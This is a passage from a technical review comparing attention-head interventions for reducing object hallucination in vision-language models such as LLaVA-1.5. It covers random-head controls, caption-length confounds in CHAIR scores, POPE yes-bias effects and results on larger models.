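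This control applies to plain scaling. AD-HH has no random-head control, but comparing its two ranking methods serves a similar purpose. The contrastive score beat the plain influence score by 12.2 points of CHAIR_S, about four times the standard error. This is a harder test than a random draw, because the plain score picks heads with a strong effect on object words. The contrastive score evidently identifies something more specific than influence.

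### A control matched by layer

To control for depth, Sandhu and colleagues trained a second adapter on 32 random heads, taking the same number from each layer as in their selected set and excluding the selected heads. They used the same caption pairs, adapter settings and training procedure for both adapters, then tested both on 200 images.

| | Images | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-head adapter | 200 | 40.0% | 13.1% |
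| Selected-head adapter | 200 | 10.0% | 5.4% |
| Selected-head adapter, main experiment | 400 | 26.5% | 10.4% |

The paper describes the random-head result as no better than the unmodified model's on the same images, but does not report the unmodified model's score. Training 32 heads is therefore not enough by itself, even when they come from the right layers.

The 10.0% is hard to reconcile with the main experiment. At a true rate of 26.5%, about 53 of 200 captions would contain a hallucinated object, but only 20 did. The difference is nearly five times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 200 images do not seem easier either, because the random-head adapter scored 40.0% on them, while the unmodified model scored 37.0% on the main 400.

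The paper doesn't explain the gap. A lower maximum caption length would probably have helped the random-head adapter too, so it doesn't easily account for the result. The selected-head adapter may have come from a different training run, or it may have produced unusually short captions in this test, but the paper doesn't report their lengths. The adapter alone scored 10.0% here, compared with between 22.25% and 26.5% in the other runs.

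The conclusion holds even with the less favourable figure. The difference between 40.0% and 26.5% is still more than three standard errors, although it compares different images. The advantage of selected heads could be between 13.5 and 30 points, and 13.5 is the safer figure to cite.

The control does not show what makes the selected heads special. Both adapters learned from caption pairs in which the preferred one was short and written by a human. An adapter that had picked up this style would probably have mentioned fewer objects and scored lower, so the adapter on the random heads may have learned very little at all. The selected heads had the largest effects in the removal test, which suggests that training them simply has more influence on the output. Sandhu and colleagues do not treat the control as proof of better grounding in the image.

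The control heads would need to affect correct words as much as the selected heads do to show whether the selected heads have a specific role in hallucination or are just influential in general. Using more than one random set would also help, because the experiment does not show how much results vary between sets. The third version of the test would need an adapter covering all heads, which Sandhu and colleagues list only as future work.

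### Training a few heads against training everything

Yang and colleagues compared three ways of fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.8% | 13.3% |
| All parameters trained | 56.3% | 15.6% |
| 30 random heads trained | 54.4% | 15.7% |
| 30 hallucination heads trained | 35.0% | 8.7% |

Training the hallucination heads gave a CHAIR_S score 19.4 points lower (better) than training random heads, a difference of about six times the standard error. Training all parameters appears to have made hallucination slightly worse, but the 4.5-point increase was measured on 500 captions and could be due to chance.

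The paper does not say whether the other two runs used the penalty on text attention, so it is unclear whether these results show that changing selected heads works better than changing the whole model. The paper defines the penalty only for hallucination heads and does not separately describe the training loss for the runs in the table.

If the full run had no penalty, it only continued ordinary training on data the model had already seen, which probably would not reduce hallucination. The comparison would then show the value of the penalty at least as much as the value of selecting heads. The result is much more interesting if the full run did include the penalty, because training could then have changed any weight in the model to reduce the same heads' attention to text, and hallucination still did not fall.

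The random-head run is similarly ambiguous. If training penalized the random heads' own text attention, the run would show that reducing text attention in 30 arbitrary heads is not enough. Otherwise, it shows only that a little extra training does not help. A random set of 30 would also contain 0.9 hallucination heads on average, though one such head would hardly change the result.

The full run presumably also trained the value matrices, and training those made hallucination worse even when Yang and colleagues did it only in the hallucination heads. So full fine-tuning could have failed because of which matrices it changed, rather than because it changed too many heads. Training the query and key matrices of all 1,024 heads with the same penalty would be a more informative comparison.

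In the table, training less than 3% of the heads reduced hallucination, but CHAIR_S was still two-thirds of its original value afterwards. This doesn't establish Yang and colleagues' conclusion that those heads are the main cause of hallucination.

Training that isn't restricted to chosen heads can also work if the data are better, so the failure of the full run applies to only one training recipe. The same paper reports results for LRV, which adds negative instructions to the training data, and REVERIE, which adds written reasons for the answers. LRV reached a CHAIR_S of 39.4% in LLaVA, only 4.4 points worse than training the hallucination heads, although its CHAIR_I of 13.1% was almost the same as the original model's. REVERIE lowered CHAIR_S only to 49.6%.

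### What happens as more heads are added?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of heads that receive ICT's shift vectors and measured F1 on POPE's random COCO questions in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL. F1 was highest at an intermediate number of heads. They suggest that steering too few misses some heads that encode the image, while steering too many disturbs heads that encode something else. They searched for the best setting between 32 and 256 heads, or 3% to 25% of the total.

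The fall could also happen simply because the total change is too large, even if the additional heads are as suitable as the first ones. If the strength per head stays the same, steering 256 heads instead of 32 adds eight times as many shifts. The paper reports that too great a strength lowers F1 when the number of heads is fixed.

The search could help separate these explanations. It included 64 heads at a strength of 32 and 256 heads at a strength of 8, which give the same product of heads and strength. If the smaller group did better, that would favour selection. But the paper publishes only the curves for one setting at a time.

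The same experiment also tested negative strengths, which push the heads' outputs in the opposite direction. F1 fell, as expected if the vectors point towards greater use of the image. This is good evidence that the direction matters, but it does not show that these heads are the right ones to steer.

Other methods also work best when they change an intermediate number of heads or layers. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on captions, damping the text part of about 11 heads per conflict group worked best, while damping more heads added little and slightly lowered object F1. In experiments by He and colleagues, doubling the outputs of image-sensitive heads helped more as they included more of the last layers, up to 14. Beyond that, caption quality deteriorated and hallucination no longer fell reliably. Neither team reduced the strength of its intervention as it added heads or layers.

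For output scaling, an all-heads version would also test something different. Doubling the output of every head in a layer doubles the contribution of the whole attention module without changing the balance between heads, while doubling half of them shifts the balance towards that half. Results from He and colleagues show that a small change in the selection can matter. When they stopped excluding heads that become unusually active without the image, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S rose from 33.3% to 36.9%. InstructBLIP's stayed the same and LLaVA-NeXT's fell slightly, so the exclusion rule clearly helps in only one of the three models.

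### Shift vectors from the wrong model

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment that is close to a random control, although they intended it to show that ICT generalizes. They added shift vectors computed in LLaVA-1.5 to the heads of Qwen-VL, which raised Qwen-VL's average F1 on the three sets of GQA questions by 4.6 points. Vectors computed in Qwen-VL itself raised it by 7.2 points.

LLaVA's vectors fit Qwen-VL because both models have 32 layers with 32 heads each. But the two language models were trained separately, so there is no obvious reason why heads with the same number should do the same job, or why the 128 numbers in their outputs should have the same meaning. If the heads do not correspond, LLaVA's vectors are close to arbitrary directions for Qwen-VL, yet they produced almost two-thirds of the gain.

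Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the vectors represent a universal direction towards visual information. They support this with a two-dimensional plot in which the two models' vectors lie close together in layer 18, though not all do in layer 16. Such a plot distorts distances, so it is weak evidence that the directions match.

The gain may instead come from switching from sampling to greedy decoding, which would improve results with any vector that did little damage. Running Qwen-VL with greedy decoding and no vectors would show whether it does, and running it with random vectors of the same length would show how much the choice of direction adds.

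### How large is the advantage over PAI?

PAI is the natural baseline for head selection because it raises image attention in every head of the layers it covers. The table gives CHAIR_S scores from the two head-level papers discussed here that report PAI in the same comparison.

| | Unmodified | PAI | Head-level method | Advantage over PAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Causal Route Gating | 52.8% | 39.1% | 34.2% | 4.9 points |
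| Qwen-VL-Chat, Causal Route Gating | 50.2% | 37.2% | 32.4% | 4.8 points |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VIB-Probe | 59.3% | 46.7% | 44.9% | 1.8 points |

All three differences favour the head-level method, but none is large. With the usual 500 captions, a gap of 4.9 points is about 1.6 times its standard error. In both models, PAI achieves roughly three-quarters of Causal Route Gating's reduction. Causal Route Gating's CHAIR_I is lower than PAI's by 1.2 points in LLaVA and 1.5 in Qwen-VL-Chat.

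Cheng and colleagues also report results for VTI, which steers the model's hidden vectors. VTI comes even closer to Causal Route Gating, with a CHAIR_S of 37.6% in LLaVA and 35.6% in Qwen-VL-Chat. Causal Route Gating's scores are lower by 3.4 and 3.2 points, respectively.

On POPE, Causal Route Gating's average accuracy is 2.8 points higher than PAI's in LLaVA, 3.3 in Qwen-VL-Chat and 2.1 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. However, the LLaVA table seems to combine results from different experiments. All nine pairs of accuracy and F1 scores for the unmodified model, VCD and OPERA match the COCO scores in the ICT paper to two decimal places. That paper used random sampling for the unmodified model, while Cheng and colleagues state that they normally use greedy decoding. The table does not show where the PAI scores came from.

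He and colleagues do not include PAI in their main comparison. The closest method they include is EAH, which strengthens the attention sinks on image tokens in shallow layers. VHR had a lower CHAIR_S than EAH in all three models, by 5.4 points in LLaVA-1.5, 8.6 in InstructBLIP and 3.2 in LLaVA-NeXT, though EAH had a slightly lower CHAIR_I in LLaVA-NeXT. These results support VHR as a method, but EAH is too different from global rescaling for them to show how VHR compares with PAI.

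### Methods do worse in other groups' papers

The margins over PAI depend heavily on who reports PAI's score. The next table compares the reductions in CHAIR_S for LLaVA reported in each method's own paper with those reported by other groups.

| Method | Own paper | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| PAI | 46.2% to 23.4% (−49%) | 52.8% to 39.1% (−26%); 59.3% to 46.7% (−21%) |
| AD-HH | 51.8% to 29.6% (−43%) | 52.2% to 33.2% (−36%) |

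PAI's effect is about half as large in the other papers as in its own. Differences in prompts, caption limits and software may account for some of this. PAI is also sensitive to its strength setting, which researchers have less reason to tune carefully when they are comparing PAI with their own method. If the figures from PAI's own paper held under the conditions of the Causal Route Gating paper, PAI would easily win that paper's comparison.

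This also happens with head-level methods. In the D-LEAF paper, SPIN lowered LLaVA's CHAIR_S from 47.1% to 29.0%. When Sandhu and colleagues ran SPIN with a limit of 128 tokens, it lowered CHAIR_S only from 51.25% to 47.5%. At 80 tokens, the score was practically unchanged, at 36.75% compared with 36.5%. They warn that these results apply to their own test conditions and don't show how well SPIN works in general.

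This variation is several times larger than the gap between PAI and Causal Route Gating. AD-HH kept more of its effect than PAI did when rerun by another group, which mildly favours selecting heads. A proper comparison would have one group tune PAI and AD-HH equally carefully on the same images, and none of the papers here provides one.

### Why did raising image attention fail in one experiment?

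Yang and colleagues saw no benefit from raising image attention, whereas the PAI and HAVAE papers report large reductions in hallucination. The experiments changed different heads in different ways, so the results may not contradict each other.

| Experiment on LLaVA | Heads changed | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | A few hallucination heads, or random heads | Image weights multiplied by 1 to 3.5 | No reduction in CHAIR_I |
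| PAI | All heads in the chosen layers | Higher image scores, plus subtraction of a text-only prediction | CHAIR_S from 46.2% to 23.4% |
| HAVAE | 450 heads with high attention to informative image tokens | Added 0.6 times the layer's average image weights | CHAIR_S from 48.2% to 18.2% |

The choice of model does not explain the disagreement, because PAI also reduced hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B in Cheng and colleagues' table. Intervention strength alone is unlikely to explain it either, because a factor of 3.5 is a large increase for a single head.

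PAI acts before the softmax, so raising the image scores automatically takes weight away from text. Yang and colleagues appear to have multiplied the weights after the softmax. For a head with weights of 0.13 on the image, 0.62 on text and 0.25 on the system prompt, the same factor of 3.5 gives the following results:

| | Image | Text | System prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
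| Multiplied after the softmax | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| Image scores raised before the softmax | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

The text weight falls by a quarter in the last row, but the ratio of image to text is the same as in the row above, so the two outputs point in the same direction and one is 33% larger. This difference could matter when the layer adds its heads together, but it is probably too small to turn a complete failure into a large success.

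The number and kind of heads are a better explanation. Hallucination heads may extract little useful information from the picture, whereas HAVAE chooses heads that already attend to informative image tokens, so giving their image part more weight is more likely to help. The random heads in Yang and colleagues' experiment did not respond either, which suggests that a small group of heads may not bring in enough visual information. Removing a harmful text contribution could work with 20 heads even if strengthening the image contribution takes hundreds.

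One could test this by applying HAVAE's change to only 20 of its best heads, or by multiplying image attention in 450 random heads. Without such tests, the effect of the number of heads can't be separated from the effect of how well they were selected.

PAI adds a subtraction step to global rescaling, so its results don't show whether rescaling works by itself. HAVAE's results are stronger evidence that more attention to the image can help, but HAVAE changes 44% of all heads, so it is about midway between targeted intervention and global rescaling.

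In *AdaIAT*, raising attention to the generated text reduced hallucination about as much as PAI did, so the balance between image and text cannot fully explain the reduction. Both methods may work by drawing attention away from something else, such as the system prompt, which Tang and colleagues regard as a source of hallucination.

### Choosing the moment instead of the head

Intervening on all heads might do little damage if done only at the few words that need it. The rest of the sentence would stay grammatical, and nobody would have to rank the heads. Jana and colleagues use this idea in BRACS, which has a threshold for adequate attention to the image.

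Their measurements also show that low attention to the image is a useful but imperfect warning, since about 72% of the object words in the lowest-attention group were correct. Intervening on every word in that group would mostly affect correct words, so the intervention would have to be mild or leave well-supported words alone.

Methods that select heads also provide evidence that timing matters. Causal Route Gating worked as well when applied only at object words as at every step, and AD-HH's threshold helped to preserve caption quality. Both experiments changed the timing but still acted only on selected heads, so neither tested the same operation on all heads at those moments.

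Sandhu and colleagues penalize object words, using the selected heads only to determine when to apply the penalty. In a test on 200 images, the penalty lowered CHAIR_S at every adapter strength, including zero. The paper does not compare the signal from these heads with the average attention of 32 random heads or of all 1,024. If either worked as well, the method would still require detecting when the model pays too little attention to the image, but not selecting particular heads to do so.

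## Do the models hallucinate less, or only say less?

The modified models usually do both. In papers that report enough detail to tell, they name fewer objects that are not in the picture, but they also leave out more objects that are. Sandhu and colleagues' adapter and object-word penalty shortened the average caption from 61.1 words to 29.6 and lowered object recall, the share of the picture's annotated objects that a caption mentions, from 78% to 70%. Nobody has published these figures for AD-HH, which has some of the largest reductions in hallucination.

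### How a shorter caption scores better

Suppose a photograph shows a table, a cup, a bowl and a spoon, and a model's caption names all four and adds a fork. One of the five objects it names is not in the photograph, so CHAIR_I is 20%, and the caption counts as hallucinated in CHAIR_S. If the model had stopped after "a table with a cup", both scores would be zero, but its recall would be 50% instead of 100%, and it would be no better at telling whether there is a fork.

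Shortening captions lowers CHAIR_S even if every mention is equally reliable. If each object has an independent 10% chance of being false, a caption with $n$ objects contains at least one error with probability $1-0.9^n$. This probability is 47% for six objects and 27% for three, while CHAIR_I stays at 10%. If errors are more common late in the caption, shortening lowers CHAIR_I too.

Errors seem to be more common late in a caption. When Sandhu and colleagues limited unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B to 64 tokens, its captions averaged 49.5 words, with a CHAIR_S of 28.0% and a CHAIR_I of 10.7%. With a limit of 128 tokens, they averaged 84.2 words and the scores rose to 51.25% and 17.9%. If the model names objects at an even rate, about 28% of the objects named in the additional text are hallucinated.

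Lowering the limit from 128 to 64 tokens reduces CHAIR_S by 45% without changing any heads. AD-HH reduced it by 43% in its own paper. The limit there was 128 tokens both with and without AD-HH, so a shorter limit does not explain that result, but the comparison shows how much output length alone can affect CHAIR_S.

### Muting heads with high or low attention to the image

Yang, Zhang and colleagues, who developed D-LEAF, tested the drawbacks of muting heads. They ranked the heads in each layer of LLaVA by total attention to image tokens. In separate runs, they muted the 15% with the most image attention (about five heads per layer), the 15% with the least, and a random 15%.

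Muting the heads with the most image attention roughly doubled the hallucination rate, so these heads evidently help the model use the picture. Muting the heads with the least reduced hallucination, but it also shortened the captions and lowered F1, which combines precision (the share of mentioned objects that are real) with recall (the share of real objects that are mentioned). Fewer hallucinations raise precision, so recall must have dropped enough to outweigh that gain.

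Yang, Zhang and colleagues blame the muting of heads in every layer, and designed D-LEAF to correct weak heads instead. But D-LEAF also lowered F1, from 77.2% to 74.9% in LLaVA, from 69.6% to 66.1% in MiniGPT-4 and from 73.9% to 70.7% in InstructBLIP. Correcting more heads in InstructBLIP lowered F1 sharply and made the answers much shorter. The researchers suggest that the model then avoids hallucinated words by giving short answers.

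### How many real objects does each method lose?

CHAIR_I and F1 together give an estimate of recall. With precision $P=1-\text{CHAIR}_I$, recall is

$$R=\frac{F_1\,P}{2P-F_1}$$

The number of false objects for each real one is $\text{CHAIR}_I/(1-\text{CHAIR}_I)$. The table applies this formula to the published averages, using the reported recall for Sandhu and colleagues. The calculation assumes that each object counts once per caption, so the results are approximate.

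| For every 100 objects in the pictures | Real objects named | False objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter and penalty, LLaVA | 78 → 70 | 14 → 7 |
| D-LEAF, LLaVA | 69 → 63 | 10 → 5 |
| D-LEAF, MiniGPT-4 | 57 → 51 | 7 → 3 |
| D-LEAF, InstructBLIP | 65 → 58 | 11 → 5 |
| HAVAE, LLaVA | 69 → 64 | 11 → 3 |

In the first four rows, the model stops naming slightly more real objects than false ones. But it had named far more real objects, so it loses about a tenth of those and half or more of the false ones. This is more selective than cutting captions short. If 28% of the objects in the later text are false, cutting that text removes about 2.5 real mentions for every false one, although some of those mentions only repeat earlier objects.

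HAVAE has the best tradeoff in the table and is the only method there that removes more false objects than real ones. Its captions mention fewer real objects than before, but its F1 stayed almost the same because higher precision offset the lower recall.

Some methods reduce hallucination without this loss. With Causal Route Gating, LLaVA's captions kept their length and mentioned slightly more of the objects in the image. VHR also left the length of LLaVA's captions almost unchanged.

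D-LEAF may also have a setting of this kind. Correcting only layers 5 to 25 of LLaVA gave a CHAIR_S of 37.0% and an F1 of 77.7%, slightly above the unmodified model's F1. Correcting layers 0 to 25 lowered CHAIR_S to 20.6% but also lowered F1 to 75.3%. By these figures, recall barely fell over the first ten points of the CHAIR_S reduction and fell about six points over the rest. However, the paper gives exactly the same CHAIR scores for layers 26 to 31, with a different F1, so one of those rows may contain a copying error.

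### Equal limits, unequal lengths

To test whether their reduction in hallucination came from truncation, Sandhu and colleagues gave every method the same token limit. Each cell shows CHAIR_S and average caption length on the same 400 photographs.

| Limit | Unmodified | SPIN | Adapter and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 28.0%, 49.5 words | 30.25%, 48.8 words | 21.5%, 27.9 words |
| 80 tokens | 36.5%, 60.8 words | 36.75%, 58.4 words | 23.0%, 29.6 words |
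| 128 tokens | 51.25%, 84.2 words | 47.5%, 78.2 words | 21.5%, 43.7 words |

The adapter and penalty lowered CHAIR_S by 23% at 64 tokens and by 58% at 128, so a difference in the maximum length cannot be the whole cause of the drop. The 64-token limit cut off many of the unmodified model's captions, which should have helped its score, but the modified model still did better.

The modified model also ended its captions earlier, before reaching the token limit. With a 64-token limit, its captions were 44% shorter than the unmodified model's. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge this, but still conclude that the test rules out shorter output as the cause of the entire reduction in hallucination. The test does not support that conclusion, because the modified model generated less under every limit.

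They interpret the widening gap as a sign that the unmodified model relies less on the image as it writes more. But the difference in length also widened. Between the lowest and highest limits, the unmodified model's output grew by 35 words and the modified model's by only 16.

The effect is much smaller when captions of similar length are compared across different token limits. The modified model's captions averaged 43.7 words at a 128-token limit, fairly close to the unmodified model's 49.5 words at a 64-token limit. CHAIR_S was 21.5% for the modified model and 28.0% for the unmodified one, a gap of 6.5 points instead of 30. CHAIR_I was 9.2% and 10.7% respectively, a difference within the margin of error.

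Even this comparison is slightly biased in both directions. The modified captions are still six words shorter, which lowers their score, but many of the unmodified captions are only the opening of a longer description, and the opening is the most reliable part. Sandhu and colleagues call a fully length-matched comparison with human ratings the most important missing control.

When used without the adapter, the penalty on object words lowered CHAIR_S by 6 points in the main experiment, but by only 1.25 points at 64 tokens and 2 points at 128. Caption length barely changed, so shorter text cannot explain these reductions. The captions may still have named fewer objects, since the penalty applies to real and hallucinated objects alike.

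In one printed example, a photograph of a kitchen, the unmodified model mentioned the refrigerator but invented an oven. The penalty alone did not remove the oven. The adapter alone removed it but introduced another false object. With both, the model kept the refrigerator and the sink and dropped the oven, but the caption was shorter and less fluent.

### SPIN at the same limits

SPIN, the head-muting method of Sarkar and colleagues, did slightly worse than the unmodified model at limits of 64 and 80 tokens and better at 128. Shorter captions could account for the whole improvement at 128 tokens. SPIN's captions were six words shorter than the unmodified model's, and the unmodified model's CHAIR_S rises by about 0.63 points per additional word between the limits of 80 and 128. At that rate, six fewer words would lower CHAIR_S by about 3.8 points, and SPIN lowered it by 3.75. CHAIR_I was the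 same to within a tenth of a point.

Sandhu and colleagues claim this only for their own test conditions, and SPIN did much better on LLaVA in the D-LEAF paper.

### Caption quality with AD-HH and TF-HH

Yang and colleagues report neither caption length nor object recall for AD-HH or for TF-HH, their method of fine-tuning hallucination heads. Yet they left out the last step of LURE, a competing method, because that step shortened LLaVA's captions by nearly 40%, which might have made the comparison unfair.

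Their evidence on quality consists of three measures of overlap with reference captions and the ratings by three students. Higher is better throughout.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unmodified | AD-HH | TF-HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, COCO / Nocaps | 17.9 / 24.6 | 17.8 / 23.1 | 18.8 / 25.5 |
| ROUGE, COCO / Nocaps | 18.8 / 21.8 | 19.1 / 21.3 | 20.0 / 22.9 |
| METEOR, COCO / Nocaps | 18.2 / 18.8 | 18.1 / 18.3 | 18.7 / 19.2 |
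| Human rating, avoiding hallucination (1–5) | 3.25 | 3.87 | 3.78 |
| Human rating, fluency and description (1–5) | 3.99 | 3.85 | 4.01 |

These scores make a collapse in quality unlikely, but captions could easily leave out real objects without the scores falling. BLEU measures how much of a caption's wording also appears in the reference, and it penalises brevity only if the caption is shorter than the reference. COCO's human captions are usually a single sentence. If Yang and colleagues used them as references, trimming a long caption could raise BLEU, which may partly explain TF-HH's higher scores. The second human rating combines fluency with description, so a fluent caption that leaves things out could still score well.

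The paper prints captions for four photographs. The unmodified model's captions average about 90 words, compared with 82 for AD-HH and 75 for TF-HH. The number of objects falls by a much larger proportion. Across the four photographs, the unmodified model names 14 objects of the kinds that CHAIR checks, while AD-HH and TF-HH name eight each. For a photograph of a bathroom, for example, the unmodified model mentions a sink, whereas AD-HH comments on how clean the room is.

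The method is meant to remove false objects, so some of this difference is an improvement. Four selected examples are also weak evidence, but they show that a caption can name far fewer objects while keeping most of its length, so recall is a better check than word count.

The ranking of the heads is better evidence that AD-HH does more than make the model cautious. Yang and colleagues kept the captions fixed when they removed each head, so caption length could not affect the result. Removing the top heads lowered the probability of hallucinated words more than the probability of correct words. Applying the full intervention to fixed captions of new photographs would test whether this also holds for all 20 heads together.

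### Gains on yes/no questions

A model can improve its POPE score by changing how often it answers yes, but not by writing less. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) examines this effect in contrastive decoding methods such as VCD, which subtract the model's prediction for a degraded input from its prediction for the original.

Given a noisy image, LLaVA-1.5-7B mostly answers no, so subtracting that prediction pushes the final answer towards yes, whatever the picture shows. Whether this helps depends on whether the model already leans towards yes or no. To demonstrate this, Yin, Si and Wang built a sham method that answers yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no are close.

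On a balanced set of questions, accuracy $A$ and the share of yes answers $Y$ determine both kinds of error. The model correctly answers yes for a share $A+Y-0.5$ of the present objects and wrongly answers yes for a share $Y-A+0.5$ of the absent ones. The last two columns give these shares, calculated from the published results.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B, greedy decoding | Accuracy | Yes answers | Present objects confirmed | Absent objects affirmed |
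|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO random, unmodified | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76% | 2% |
| COCO random, VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85% | 8% |
| COCO random, sham method | 89.6% | 44.2% | 84% | 5% |
| GQA adversarial, unmodified | 80.9% | 54.0% | 85% | 23% |
| GQA adversarial, VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91% | 35% |

On the COCO questions, VCD raised accuracy by 1.5 points, but the model said nearly four times as often that an absent object was present, so it hallucinated more by the definition of object hallucination. The sham method raised accuracy even more. On the GQA questions, where the model already said yes too often, VCD lowered accuracy.

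A method can also appear to help because it turns sampling into something close to greedy decoding. VCD does this by discarding any word less than a tenth as likely as the top one. When asked about a cell phone that was not in the image, LLaVA gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. The filter removes "yes", so sampling can only give the right answer, "no".

Yin, Si and Wang applied this filter to sampling without the rest of VCD. On GQA, it gave LLaVA-1.5-7B 1.3 of VCD's 1.4-point improvement on the popular split, 1.2 of 1.3 points on the adversarial split and 1.6 of 2.8 points on the random split. Their claim that the filter accounts for almost the entire gain fits the first two splits but is too strong for the random one.

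### Does this criticism apply to head-level methods?

Yin, Si and Wang tested only contrastive decoding, but the problem with sampling also applies to ICT, whose paper compares ICT under greedy decoding with a baseline that uses sampling. The D-LEAF paper reports both sampled and greedy baselines. On POPE's random split, InstructBLIP scored 79.4% with sampling, 86.2% with greedy decoding and 86.7% with D-LEAF, so D-LEAF's gain is 7.3 points over the sampled baseline but only half a point over the greedy one.

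The shift towards yes is less of a concern for most head-level methods, because they do not subtract a prediction that favours no. ICT is again the exception, because its whole gain on COCO came from answering yes for more of the objects that were present. AD-HH and VHR hardly changed POPE scores, so there is little gain to explain.

Answering "no" more often can also look like an improvement, especially on the adversarial split, where models tend to say "yes" too often. D-LEAF's results for LLaVA on that split suggest such a shift. Its accuracy of 84.9% and F1 of 82.1% imply that the model said "yes" to 69% of the objects that were present, down from 76%, and to almost none of the absent ones, down from 22%. The near-zero rate is hard to believe because the model still said "yes" to about 9% of absent objects on the easier popular split, so at least one of the two adversarial scores is probably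 wrong.

Yin, Si and Wang recommend that researchers also report how many correct answers a method turns into wrong ones. Readers could then easily recognise a method that mainly shifts answers in one direction, even if it raises accuracy.

For free-form text, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) reports that the contrastive adjustment strengthens hallucinated object words as often as it weakens them. Replacing the adjustment with random noise left benchmark scores the same or improved them. In the closest equivalent test for AD-HH, scaling hallucination heads lowered CHAIR_I much more than scaling random heads, so the choice of heads did matter.

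## Do the interventions work on newer models, and what do they cost to run?

Most of the evidence for head-level interventions comes from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 2023 model. AD-HH, which stops selected heads from attending to text, lowered CHAIR_S by 43% in that model but by at most about 20% in four larger ones. Running time ranges from almost normal with ICT to more than twice normal with Causal Route Gating.

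### AD-HH on larger models

Yang and colleagues ran AD-HH on four more models, with the same settings and COCO captions. Each cell in the middle columns gives CHAIR_S followed by CHAIR_I, in per cent.

| | Greedy | AD-HH | Relative reduction in CHAIR_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.8 / 13.3 | 29.6 / 8.0 | 43% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 48.6 / 12.4 | 38.8 / 9.4 | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 28.4 / 7.4 | 22.6 / 4.9 | 20% |
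| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 23.2 / 6.4 | 20.4 / 5.6 | 12% |
| Chameleon-30B | 38.0 / 12.6 | 34.8 / 12.5 | 8% |

All four models' scores improved, but chance could explain the improvement in two of them. With 500 captions, the drop in score is about three standard errors for LLaVA-1.5-13B, about two for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, and only about one for each of the other two.

In Chameleon-30B, CHAIR_I hardly moved, so about the same share of the objects it named were hallucinated. If its CHAIR_S fell, that may be because the captions mentioned fewer objects. A weak effect in this model would fit the theory that hallucination heads retain behavior from a text-only language model. Chameleon learned from images and text together from the start, so it was not built on such a model. But one model is too few to test the theory.

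The result for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision is hard to interpret for a different reason. This model takes in the image through separate cross-attention layers instead of putting image tokens in the text sequence, so heads in its other layers can attend only to text. With a threshold of 0.4, AD-HH would remove the text attention of a selected head in those other layers at every step where the system prompt held less than 60% of the head's attention weight. It is unclear how the rule worked in practice.

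Without any intervention, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision had a CHAIR_S of 28.4% and LLaVA-1.6-34B had 23.2%, both lower than LLaVA-1.5-7B with AD-HH. Switching to a newer model may therefore reduce invented objects as much as the intervention does, though the models may also differ in how much text they produce.

### Do larger models have fewer hallucination heads?

Yang and colleagues counted a head as a salient hallucination head if its contrastive score was above a quarter of the model's highest score. These heads also become a smaller share of all heads.

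| | LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-13B | LLaVA-34B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 1,024 | 1,600 | 3,360 |
| Salient hallucination heads | 42 | 37 | 10 |
| Share | 4.1% | 2.3% | 0.3% |

The share of salient heads falls steeply as the models get larger, but most of the difference between the two smaller models arises because the 13B model has more heads in total. If it still had 42 salient heads, they would make up 2.6% of its 1,600. The number of salient heads falls mainly between 13B and 34B.

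Besides being larger, the 34B model belongs to the later LLaVA-1.6 series, takes images with up to four times as many pixels, and uses a Yi language model instead of Vicuna. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the language model, the amount and source of the data, and how the model encodes images.

The cutoff also depends on a single head, because it is a quarter of the model's highest score. A top score of 0.010 puts the cutoff at 0.0025, while a top score of 0.006 would lower it to 0.0015 and let more heads pass. The colour scales on the published maps run to 0.010 for the 34B model and 0.006 for the 13B, so the 34B model may have had the stricter cutoff. Counting heads above one fixed score would avoid this.

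AD-HH works less well in larger models. Its relative reduction in hallucination was less than half as large in LLaVA-1.5-13B as in the 7B model. The 13B model has almost as many salient heads, so a shortage of hallucination heads does not explain the difference. The settings may suit the 7B model better because Yang and colleagues tuned them on it. Larger models may also have more heads that compensate for the ones AD-HH changes, as Kim and colleagues' experiments with blocked heads suggest.

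### Other methods on newer models

The gains from other methods do not always shrink much on newer models. VHR, which doubles the outputs of image-sensitive heads, lowered CHAIR_S by 33% in LLaVA-1.5-7B but by only 14% in LLaVA-NeXT (also called LLaVA-1.6). VIB-Probe, which scales down heads that a detector associates with hallucination, lowered CHAIR_S by 24% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 21% in LLaVA-1.6-7B.

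Zhang and colleagues also trained the VIB-Probe detector on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 2025 model. On COCO captions its AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and on POPE it was 0.97 for both. Hallucination can therefore still be detected from the heads' outputs in the newer model. However, they report mitigation results only for the two LLaVA models, so their results don't show whether changing the heads would reduce hallucination in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

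Cheng and colleagues tested Causal Route Gating on the widest range of newer models. The method weakens the text part of selected heads. The table gives average accuracy and F1 over the three POPE splits.

| | Unmodified | Causal Route Gating | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 81.4 / 79.7 | 87.7 / 86.6 | 6.3 / 7.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 83.1 / 82.8 | 87.9 / 87.9 | 4.8 / 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.0 / 84.3 | 89.7 / 88.6 | 5.7 / 4.2 |
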